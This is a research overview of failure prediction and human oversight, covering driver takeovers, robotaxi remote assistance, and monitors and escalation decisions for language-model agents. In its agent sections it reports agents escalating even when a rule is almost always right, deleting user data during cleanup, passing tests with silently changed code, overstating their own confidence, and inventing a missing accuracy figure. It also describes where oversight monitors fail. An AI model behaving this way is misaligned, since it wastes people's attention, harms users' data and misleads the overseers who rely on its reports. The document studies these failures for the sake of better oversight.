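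Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. After they removed takeovers they could not interpret and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, 6,206 (38%) remained.

Even these do not show that a crash would have followed, because once the driver brakes, nobody can observe whether the car would have braked by itself a moment later. Researchers could instead replay the scene in simulation with the automation left on, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their four-legged robot.

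The triggers also differ between systems. Pressing the brake commonly switches off automatic speed control. Pressing the accelerator switches it off in some cars but only briefly overrides it in others, so the same action may or may not count as a disengagement. According to TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), either a signal from the car or the driver's own decision could start a takeover in BMW's test cars. Drivers initiated 92.5% of the takeovers in the benchmark described in *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The number of takeovers depends on the drivers' caution as much as on the car's ability. A company that tells its test drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt may report more disengagements per mile than a competitor with a worse car and bolder drivers.

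### Predictors trained on past failures

Hecker and colleagues used disagreement with a human driver, rather than disengagements, as their sign of failure. They divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a network on the first part to predict steering and speed from camera images and the car's recent movements. They then compared its predictions on the second part with what the human driver had done, and labelled a scene hazardous if the steering angle or speed differed by more than a set amount at any point in the next two seconds. They trained another network to predict this label and tested it on the third part.

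They then assumed that a person would drive a fixed share of the time, in the scenes with the highest predicted risk. With a share of 10%, this improved safety by 52.5% over handing control to the person at regular intervals, under their loosest definition of a hazard (a difference of at least 10 degrees or 5 km/h). Under their strictest definition (5 degrees or 2 km/h), the gain was only 6.9%. Learned prediction also worked better than the driving network's own uncertainty, as it did in the robot experiments.

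A disagreement is not necessarily dangerous, though. The driving network often failed at intersections, partly because it did not know the car's destination and so could not tell which way the driver would turn. The experiment also assumed that the person would always drive correctly after a handover.

*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) trained two models on real disengagements of BMW test cars. One used camera images to recognize generally difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance. The other used data such as speed and steering to detect sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. The system averaged the two models' probabilities and predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a 20% false positive rate.

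Accuracy counts both the failures that the system caught and the safe situations in which it correctly gave no warning, so the hit rate it implies depends on how common failures were in the test. If half the cases were failures, the figures would imply a hit rate of about 90%. Failures were certainly more common in the data than in ordinary driving. TUM reports around 2,500 interventions, and Kuhn and colleagues describe 14 hours of driving. If both figures refer to the same data, a driver intervened every 20 seconds on average, which suggests that the 14 hours consist of short extracts from much longer drives.

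The false positive rate would be a serious problem on an ordinary journey. A system that made one prediction every seven seconds would make about 514 an hour, and a 20% false positive rate would produce about 100 false warnings an hour. That may be acceptable if a warning only slows the car slightly, but not if it makes a person stop reading.

Hofbauer's *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes a related method, a classifier trained on sequences of the car's planned paths. The sequences were collected over six months of test drives and ended either in success or in one of more than 2,600 disengagements. The classifier beat earlier methods that used similarly simple data by more than 3% in an analysis of hits against false alarms. Like the camera system, it treats the car as a black box, so it could work with another manufacturer's software. But both methods learn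 from situations in which someone intervened or the car disengaged by itself, so a dangerous situation would count as successful driving if neither the driver nor the car noticed it and it happened to end well.

The *BATON* benchmark shows how much a predictor can improve when its input includes the start of the takeover. It contains 1,793 takeovers from about 162 hours of driving by 150 people. In the main test, a model receives five seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next three. One version of the task includes the brake, accelerator and steering signals. The other leaves them out, and its takeover examples all end at least one second before the driver's first movement.

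With the driver's actions included, a standard statistical model predicted takeovers with an average precision of 0.478, compared with 0.12 for guessing. Without them, it scored 0.056, compared with 0.035 for guessing. Nearly all of the model's apparent ability to predict takeovers came from detecting feet or hands that were already moving. Longer recordings, video of the driver and more elaborate models barely helped. At one false alarm per hour, the best system caught 28% of takeovers with data on the driver's actions and at most 2% without it.

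Wang and colleagues also tested a predictor already in use: the probability of disengagement output by the driving model in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. On the few test routes with the necessary logs, and with the driver's actions visible, the predictor's average precision was 0.293. The benchmark's simple model scored 0.771 on the same data, and guessing would have scored 0.122.

These results are compatible with the seven-second warnings from Munich. The Munich system could raise far more false alarms, and it was trained on data from test cars that had reached the limits of their ability. Many of the takeovers in *BATON* presumably had nothing to do with danger, such as when a driver wanted to leave the motorway, and a safety monitor doesn't need to predict those. But the comparison shows that a high accuracy figure is of little use in judging a warning system unless the number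 of false alarms per hour is also known.

### Monitors for unfamiliar and uncertain situations

Anomaly monitors need no examples of failure. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) built one called SelfOracle using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained the autoencoder on images from normal driving in a simulator. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than images like these, so a large reconstruction error indicates that driving conditions differ from those in training. To set the alarm threshold, they fitted a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving and chose the value that only 5% or 1% of those errors should exceed. They averaged the error over several images so that a single unusual image would not trigger an alarm.

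They then ran three driving networks on three tracks with darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a hit only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. At the 5% setting, the best version caught 77% of these failures. Its false alarm rate was about 5% of windows in familiar conditions and 12% in altered ones, and 28% of its alarms in altered conditions were real. At the 1% setting, the false alarm rate in familiar conditions fell to 0.2%, but the hit rate fell to 56%. Stocco and Calzana's introduction reports the 77% hit rate with a 1% false alarm rate in familiar conditions, but neither setting achieved both in their detailed results.

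With three-second windows, a false-alarm rate of 5% means roughly 55 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, and a rate of 0.2% means two or three. The stricter setting might therefore be tolerable in good weather, but it misses nearly half the failures.

The warning time is also less impressive than it seems. Predictions made six seconds before a failure were almost as good as later ones, but Stocco and Calzana suggest this may be because the tracks were full of unusual conditions throughout. An alarm could be a response to the snow rather than the coming crash. This makes the monitor useful for deciding whether a car should drive in snow at all, but less useful for choosing when to call a person.

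A car can also fail in familiar conditions. The tests in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) included driving networks with deliberately introduced faults, run in sunshine. Three seconds before a failure, SelfOracle caught only 41% of these cases, because the images looked normal. An ensemble of ten driving networks caught 87%. Its score was the disagreement between the networks' steering, much like the score ThriftyDAgger uses with robots.

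Across all the tests, which included bad weather, the ensemble caught every failure one second ahead, 98% two seconds ahead and 88% three seconds ahead. At three seconds, 23% of its alarms were false. However, the car was following a simulated track at 30 mph, and each of the three sets of tests had only one fault-free run. Grewal and colleagues also reported each method at the threshold that gave it the best results. Ensemble disagreement did less well in Cai and colleagues' driving tests, where the car had to deal with traffic.

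A monitor can also examine a network's internal activity, but this may not add much. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict when a driving system's planned path would differ from the recorded path by more than two metres on average. A classifier trained on the planner's internal activity achieved an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.924 for one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Adding the internal activity to these inputs brought no clear improvement.

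This test is partly circular because the planned path helps predict the error and also determines it. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with failures that depended on information hidden from the simpler monitor, such as the distance to other road users and contact with the edge of the road. Adding internal activity still did not measurably improve the predictions. In a separate test on a system that maps lanes, a monitor that flags unfamiliar internal activity reached an AUROC of at most 0.729, compared with 0.780 for a classifier trained to predict errors from that activity and 0.825 for one that used the system's visible output. Both tests used recorded images, so the scores do not measure how much warning a driver would get.

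### Time to collision

Physical measures of danger can be calculated without access to the driving software. The most common is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap is 20 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. Its inverse, here 0.25 per second, measures looming, which is how quickly an obstacle seems to grow as a driver approaches it.

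Wang and Zhou tested whether looming predicts takeovers. They fitted a model of braking to drivers' behaviour after taking over, then applied it to the moments before the takeover to calculate how much looming there would have been if a person had been driving. The difference between actual and calculated looming shows how much faster the automated car was closing the gap than a typical driver would have.

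Each additional 0.01 per second of this excess raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. But adding the excess to a model that already included speed, looming and similar measures improved its AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.765. A quarter of a second is also far too little notice for a person to react. A signal like this could help an automatic braking system set its braking force, or help an analyst explain a takeover afterwards.

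It also depends on the car detecting the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 critical cases in which the car was rapidly approaching another vehicle. In 97 of them, that vehicle was plainly visible in the video, but the car's own data omitted it, recorded it late or did not match the video. They could not determine the cause. In some of these cases the car may have made a confident mistake, and a time to collision calculated from the same faulty data would not have given a timely warning.

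The table lists the methods with both a published warning time and a published false-alarm rate. Their definitions of failure differ too much for a ranking.

| Method | What it predicts | Notice | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Disengagements of BMW test cars | 7 s | Over 85% accuracy | 20% of safe cases |
| SelfOracle, 5% setting | Simulated crashes and departures from the road | Over 4 s | 77% caught | 5% of safe windows in familiar conditions, 12% in altered ones |
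| SelfOracle, 1% setting | The same | Over 4 s | 56% caught | 0.2% and 5% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | Simulated departures from the road | 3 s | 88% caught | 23% of alarms |
| *BATON*, driver's actions visible | Takeovers on public roads | Up to 3 s | 28% caught | One per hour |
| *BATON*, driver's actions hidden | Takeovers on public roads | At least 1 s | At most 2% caught | One per hour |

### How people take over

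Whether a few seconds' notice is enough depends on the driver. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies measured how takeover time varies with the time available, the driver's other activities, the form of the request and the urgency of the situation. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone.

In experiments by Eriksson and Stanton, cited by Wang and Zhou, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, with a long tail of slow responses. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 210 metres in seven seconds and about 770 metres in 25.7. People would hurry in an emergency, so the longest times do not apply directly to a sudden hazard. But a system designed around the average driver would still give slower drivers too little time.

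Drivers who respond quickly may still respond poorly, because they can put their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic. Their understanding and mental load both affect what they do next. Most experiments measure these effects in driving simulators, where researchers time responses from an explicit request and crashes cause no injuries. The recordings from real cars have no common starting signal, but they show what happens to the car after the driver takes over.

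In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the automation disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often continued to grow after disengagement. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. An estimated quarter of the 2,031 cases were still unresolved after five seconds.

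Time to collision can fall even when the driver is reacting well. Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the closing speed is 5 metres per second, and the driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by 1 metre per second every second. The car stops closing after five seconds, with 7.5 metres to spare. The time to collision still dips from 4 seconds to just under 3.9 before it recovers, because at first the gap shrinks by a larger proportion each second than the closing speed does.

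In 40% of the 323 reviewed cases of rapid closing, however, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In 17%, the driver braked harder than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity. These drivers were responsible for watching the road and had chosen when to take over. A driver who was reading when the request came would probably need more time to reach the same level of control.

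The harm a false alarm does also depends on who or what receives it. Stocco and Calzana describe false alarms as uncomfortable but not dangerous, and Grewal and colleagues weight missed failures much more heavily than false alarms in their main score. That makes sense if the alarm triggers an automatic response, such as slowing down. But a person called 55 times an hour without reason may stop responding, so false alarms can also lead to missed failures.

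### Testing on the rare dangerous moments

Dangerous moments make up very little of driving time. The drivers in *BATON* took over about 11 times per hour, including the time they spent driving manually. Wang and Zhou screened their collection of takeovers for narrow safety margins, unusual motion and strong driver reactions, and reviewed 749 critical cases, fewer than one for every 20 takeovers. Crashes are much rarer, so nearly all the driving an engineer does to measure a car's crash rate will be uneventful.

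Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used this imbalance to speed up testing. They trained the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would reveal most. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every step in the training data is harmless and contains no information about crashes. They therefore removed the harmless steps from the recordings, joined the critical ones together and trained only on those. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

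The tester has to correct for making dangerous events more common in simulation than they are on the road. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 km, and the car under test crashes in one of every 100 cut-ins. Its true crash rate is then one per million km. A tester who simulates 10,000 cut-ins will see about 100 crashes, or 0.01 per cut-in. Multiplying this by the frequency of cut-ins, one per 10,000 km, gives the true rate. To see 100 crashes in ordinary driving, the car would have to cover about 100 million km.

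This calculation requires knowing how often dangerous manoeuvres occur in real traffic. Du and Driggs-Campbell designed their crash search for cases without that information. Their simulated cars choose between actions such as braking and changing lanes, and each car's choice depends on the others, which makes the likelihood of a given combination hard to calculate. They replaced likelihood with a score for danger. Their search can therefore find worse failures, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they would happen on a real road.

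Concentrating on critical moments helps a tester more than it helps a supervisor. A tester working in simulation controls the other cars and can make one cut in at will, while a supervisor has to notice a car cutting in, in time to respond, during hours of ordinary driving. Simulating a harmless moment by mistake wastes only computing time, whereas checking one uses up the supervisor's attention. The tester can also let the simulated car crash to find out what would have happened.

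A supervisor also needs to know which critical moments the car will handle badly. In the example, the car handles 99 of every 100 dangerous cut-ins correctly. A tester can use all 100 to measure that proportion, but a supervisor who took over at every one would intervene unnecessarily 99 times, adding some risk each time.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already depend on limited human attention. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Some of the American agents form a special team that responds to collisions.

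These staffing figures don't show how often the cars request help, but they limit how much time agents can spend helping. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the agents could spend an average of at most about one minute and 45 seconds on each ride. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, each could occupy an agent for an average of at most 2.3% of the time. The true share must be lower, because agents need free time between requests to prevent long queues. A blocked road or a power cut could still cause many cars to request help at once.

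Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey it had never used remote driving on US roads. Some American staff can make a stopped car move forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo said this had happened only in training. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, which summarizes the same letter, adds that remote workers give advice only when the car requests it, that the car can reject the advice, and that nobody passively monitors the live video.

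Network delay is one reason these agents are better used for advice than for driving. According to Particle.news, Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from abroad. A round trip therefore takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed covers 9 to 15 metres. The person's thinking time adds to the delay. Half a second hardly matters when a car has stopped at an unusual obstacle.

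Regulators have not yet settled what delay is acceptable. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked Waymo and six other companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene and how long the connection takes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The delays varied, and the companies appeared to be deciding for themselves when a delay becomes a safety risk.

The advice can also be wrong. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. A request for help therefore protects passengers only if the human adviser understands the scene or the car can recognize bad advice. If the car asked because it did not understand the scene, it may not be able to judge the answer.

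The greater weakness of this arrangement is that it relies on the car to ask for help. If nobody watches the live video, a car that misreads a situation with full confidence will continue without help. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the state's motor vehicle department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, affecting five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

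The incursions alone do not show whether the cars drove in without asking for help or asked and received bad advice. In the first case, the cars need a better way to recognize construction zones they cannot handle. In the second, more requests would not have helped. The cars' request logs could show which happened if they record when each car asked and what the agent replied.

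## Language-model agents: finding the failing run and the decisive step

A language-model agent leaves a fuller record than a driverless car's request log, because its commands, their results and its messages are all text. Researchers have collected thousands of these records and labelled whether the run succeeded, which step went wrong, or which decision the user later objected to. They can then score each run or step and compare the scores with the labels, without running the agent again.

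Researchers can use the labels to test detection and localization. Detection means telling runs that will fail from runs that will succeed. Localization means picking out the step where a correction would help most, although most studies instead test whether a method finds the step that somebody labelled as the mistake.

### Where the warning signals come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities and their entropy take almost no extra computation to obtain, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that scores summed over many tokens partly measure length. If long answers are wrong more often, such a score can seem to predict errors even when it contains no information beyond length.

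Token entropy also depends on wording. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The entropy over the three sentences is about 1.6 bits, although they all name the same city. Semantic entropy corrects for this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring the entropy over the groups, which is zero here. Actions are harder to group because two commands with different wording may list the same files, while two that differ by one character may delete different storage volumes.

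Disagreement between samples is a related signal. The model answers the same question several times, and the score is high if the answers conflict. For an agent this can mean sampling whole runs, which takes a lot of compute. The method also misses consistent mistakes, because a model that always takes the customers' volume for leftover test data will give the same answer every time.

Researchers can also ask the model to assess its own work. It can state a probability that its action is right or that the whole task will succeed (stated confidence), or reread its finished answer and judge whether it is right (self-judged correctness). The evidence collected in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* is mixed. Large models judged their answers to multiple-choice questions fairly well, but models do not reliably find their own errors, and training on human preferences can make their stated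 confidence too high.

The remaining signal comes from a monitor, an outside model that reads the transcript. The monitor does not rely on the agent's self-assessment, but it has to find and interpret a few important lines in a long record.

### Why step probabilities do not multiply

Calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* illustrates this with a coin flip. In the example, an agent takes two steps, and both succeed only if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each step's confidence is still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

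For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. The coin examples are the extremes, ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Multiplication does work if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded, but an agent that reports its confidence in one action does not necessarily report that number.

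The paper found this effect in real runs of agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. A planning program labeled a step correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates for the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49% of runs would still be free of mistakes, but 62% were. The estimate was too low because mistakes tended to fall in the same runs.

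Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can instead overestimate its chance of success, because overconfidence compounds across steps. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four independent steps but is right only 80% of the time, the product is 81%, while the true chance of getting all four right is 41%. In a test with chains of four unrelated questions, the average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 per step and 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain.

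### Stated confidence against the step number

Because of this, the paper scores predictions about the whole run directly. At each checkpoint, here every step, the agent states the probability that the task will eventually succeed. The measure sorts these estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each bin's average estimate with the share of its checkpoints that came from successful runs:

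TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |success rate in bin m − average estimate in bin m|,

where nₘ of the n checkpoints fall in bin m. TC-ECE stands for trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, and zero is perfect.

A low TC-ECE can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If an agent always states 50%, and the success rate is 70% among early checkpoints and 30% among an equal number of late ones, TC-ECE is zero. The paper therefore also reports the signed gap (the average estimate minus the success rate) at each step number.

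In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by searching through documents, taking at most six steps per question. On average, its estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Estimates late in the run were also too high in the other three experiments, one with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions and two in ALFWorld. Relying on these estimates to monitor a run would therefore give the most false reassurance near its end.

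The paper then compared stated confidence with a baseline, a simple statistical model that uses only the step number and is fitted to the outcomes of other runs.

| Test | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
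| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did (0.591 against 0.562), but the difference could be chance. In ALFWorld, the step number was much better, and Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen, and its confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, but its calibration error was twice Qwen's.

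The step number works in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, while failing runs continue toward the 50-step limit. It helps a reviewer decide which runs to stop, but not which action to review. The comparison is also slightly unfair to stated confidence, which had no past outcomes to learn from. Adjusting the stated estimates to fit past outcomes corrected their calibration but did not improve their ranking. For Llama, the adjusted estimates were nearly all equal to the average success rate. All four models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the size of these gaps may have changed. Any new confidence score should still outperform the step-number baseline, which is easy to compute.

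Another easy mistake with recorded runs is to predict success from a run's total length, which isn't known while the agent is still working. On HotpotQA, runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that reached the sixth step succeeded 13% of the time. A predictor that uses total length therefore looks good, with an AUROC of 0.645.

According to ALFWorld's step labels, in runs with at least one mistake, the first came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in their action at that step. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later undid the damage, meaning that the remaining plan returned to its earlier length. Yet at most one in ten succeeded. The paper attributes this low success rate to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder chores probably also produced both more mistakes and more failures,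 so the early mistake may not fully explain it.

### Naming the step that went wrong

The studies of failure attribution start from runs already known to have failed. An early test, Who&When (2025), collects 184 failures by teams of agents that used tools to answer questions. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, typically about ten steps long, and a hand-built team produced the other 58, typically about 32 steps long. For each run, human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure.

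Step accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if it names exactly that step. Agent accuracy is more lenient because one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. The step accuracies first reported for Who&When were 25.5% on one part of the collection and 8.8% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). For comparison, a random guess in a run of ten steps is right 10% of the time.

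Researchers have tried having a model read the whole run at once, judge the steps one by one, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining steps contains the error. A later system, AgenTracer, used an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task, which identified the step with the error more accurately than larger general models.

The newer collections are much bigger. *CatchBench* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 runs from 26 benchmarks, in which researchers inserted the errors deliberately. The task is now close to solved for the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left those runs out because attribution on them was "nearly saturated", and tested only on 1,750 multi-agent runs.

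That is fast progress in about a year, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Inserted errors are easy to label because the researcher knows exactly where they are, but they can leave traces that natural mistakes would not. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove background data from Who&When Pro that revealed the positions of inserted errors.

*Structural Baselines Matter* also points out that a method can gain accuracy just by exploiting where the labelled step usually falls. If 30% of the labels in a collection fell on the second step, a program that always answered "step 2" would score 30% without reading anything. The paper therefore reports how far a method exceeds a baseline that uses position alone. Few of the earlier accuracy figures allow for this, so some of that accuracy may come from position.

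Expert labels are also expensive, and two recent methods avoid training on them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) scores each step by comparing it with a reference collection of runs known only to have failed. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) computes a reward for every step and picks the step with the lowest reward. Both methods still need human labels for evaluation.

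### Decisions that a user would want to check

A run can pass its own tests and still contain a choice the user would have rejected. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a monitor can find such consequential decisions in software work and point to the evidence. It has three parts with 100 cases each.

The first part, SpecGAP, deletes several requirements from the description of a finished program. The monitor has to notice which important behaviours the shortened description does not cover. SilentSwap leaves the description unchanged but alters five behaviours in the code, in ways that the program's existing tests do not detect. One change makes a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning where the description requires an exact match.

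The third part, FeedbackTrace, is closest to everyday oversight. It uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent did. Sun and colleagues cut the record just before the objection, and the monitor has to name the decision the user should have confirmed. In one case, the agent's cleanup deleted data the user wanted to keep.

Eight models acted as monitors, first with the original material and then with a summary that groups related evidence and links it to the source.

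| What the score measures (0 to 1) | Original material | With grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap: changed behaviour understood | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: at least one correct piece of evidence cited | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Even the best monitor failed to cite the right evidence in about four of every ten FeedbackTrace cases. Grouping the evidence produced modest gains in most comparisons. The monitors' instructions specified that every session contained a decision to find, so these scores measure only how well the monitors located it.

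In a separate test, three of the models had to decide whether a case contained anything worth reporting. Half of the 100 cases in each part did. On FeedbackTrace with the original record, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90% of the cases that warranted one and 88% of those that did not, so its alarms barely distinguished the two groups. GLM-5.3 with grouped evidence did better, raising an alarm in 54% of the cases that warranted one and 16% of those that did not. If one session in twenty contained a decision worth reporting, about 15% of GLM-5.3's alarms would be correct.

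The monitor's failures were mostly errors of judgment. Sun and colleagues found that the monitor had the relevant evidence available in every miss they examined in FeedbackTrace, and in roughly three-quarters or more of those in SpecGAP. With the original records, the average rate of citing correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, since long sessions may also contain harder decisions.

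FeedbackTrace has the same weakness as the records of driver interventions, because users object only to what they notice. Correctly flagging a harmful choice that the user missed does not improve a monitor's score.

### When the agent decides to ask

A company can let the agent itself decide when to hand a decision to a person, instead of relying on a monitor. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measures how eight models do this. The models predicted four kinds of recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a hotel guest cancelled. Each prompt included a simple rule and the share of past cases in which the rule was right. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

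Each model's implicit threshold, estimated from these choices, is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and Qwen3.5-9B's was 56%, so these models acted on predictions barely better than chance. GPT-5-nano's was 91% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimates exceeded 100%, so these models tended to escalate even when the rule was almost always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could therefore get far fewer escalations with the same instructions.

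The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no accuracy figure. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Some of the error canceled out in averages. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

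They then told the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes a 75% chance of being right the best threshold for acting. For Qwen3.5-9B, this information alone barely changed the share of correct choices between acting and escalating. Combined with longer reasoning before the answer, it raised that share from 62% to 79%, and GPT-5-mini's from 65% to 87%.

Training Qwen further on worked examples of the calculation raised the share to almost exactly 100%, even on a kind of task left out of the training. But when the prompt did not include the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, and its share fell to about 84%. The training therefore taught the model to apply the escalation rule but not to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, which is the harder part for an agent in the middle of a task.

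Agents also differ in the quality of their questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* measures the burden on the user with an attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

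The paper tested eight models on customer-service tasks in which a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Limits of one to three questions cut the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. Agents presumably earn part of that reward without asking anything, so the limits probably preserve a smaller share of the benefit from asking. Checking each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers cut the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, with little loss of reward.

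How often a model asked questions did not predict how much it gained. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model. These results concern missing preferences, such as which size a customer wants, and not mistakes the agent makes confidently. An agent can usually tell when a preference is missing.

### How much review a reliability target requires

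Escalation rules can also be applied to finished results. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review an agent needs to meet a set standard. They gave 16 agent systems 750 medical record audits. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system returned a verdict and a stated confidence, and a clinician received every verdict whose confidence was below a threshold.

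The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviewers).

Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if the lower confidence limit of R was at least 76%. No clinicians took part. The calculation assumes reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive.

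GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so they would tie in an ordinary ranking. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 29.6%. Sonnet's confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601 for GPT-5.4. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

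Both systems were well above the target, at an estimated 85.6% for Sonnet and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. If clinicians had reviewed a random 29.6% of Sonnet's cases, R would have been about 78%. Choosing cases by stated confidence therefore added roughly eight points, even though its AUROC of 0.681 is modest. Confidence may be more useful here than in ALFWorld because the agent states it after finishing the task, and because the audits are all similar.

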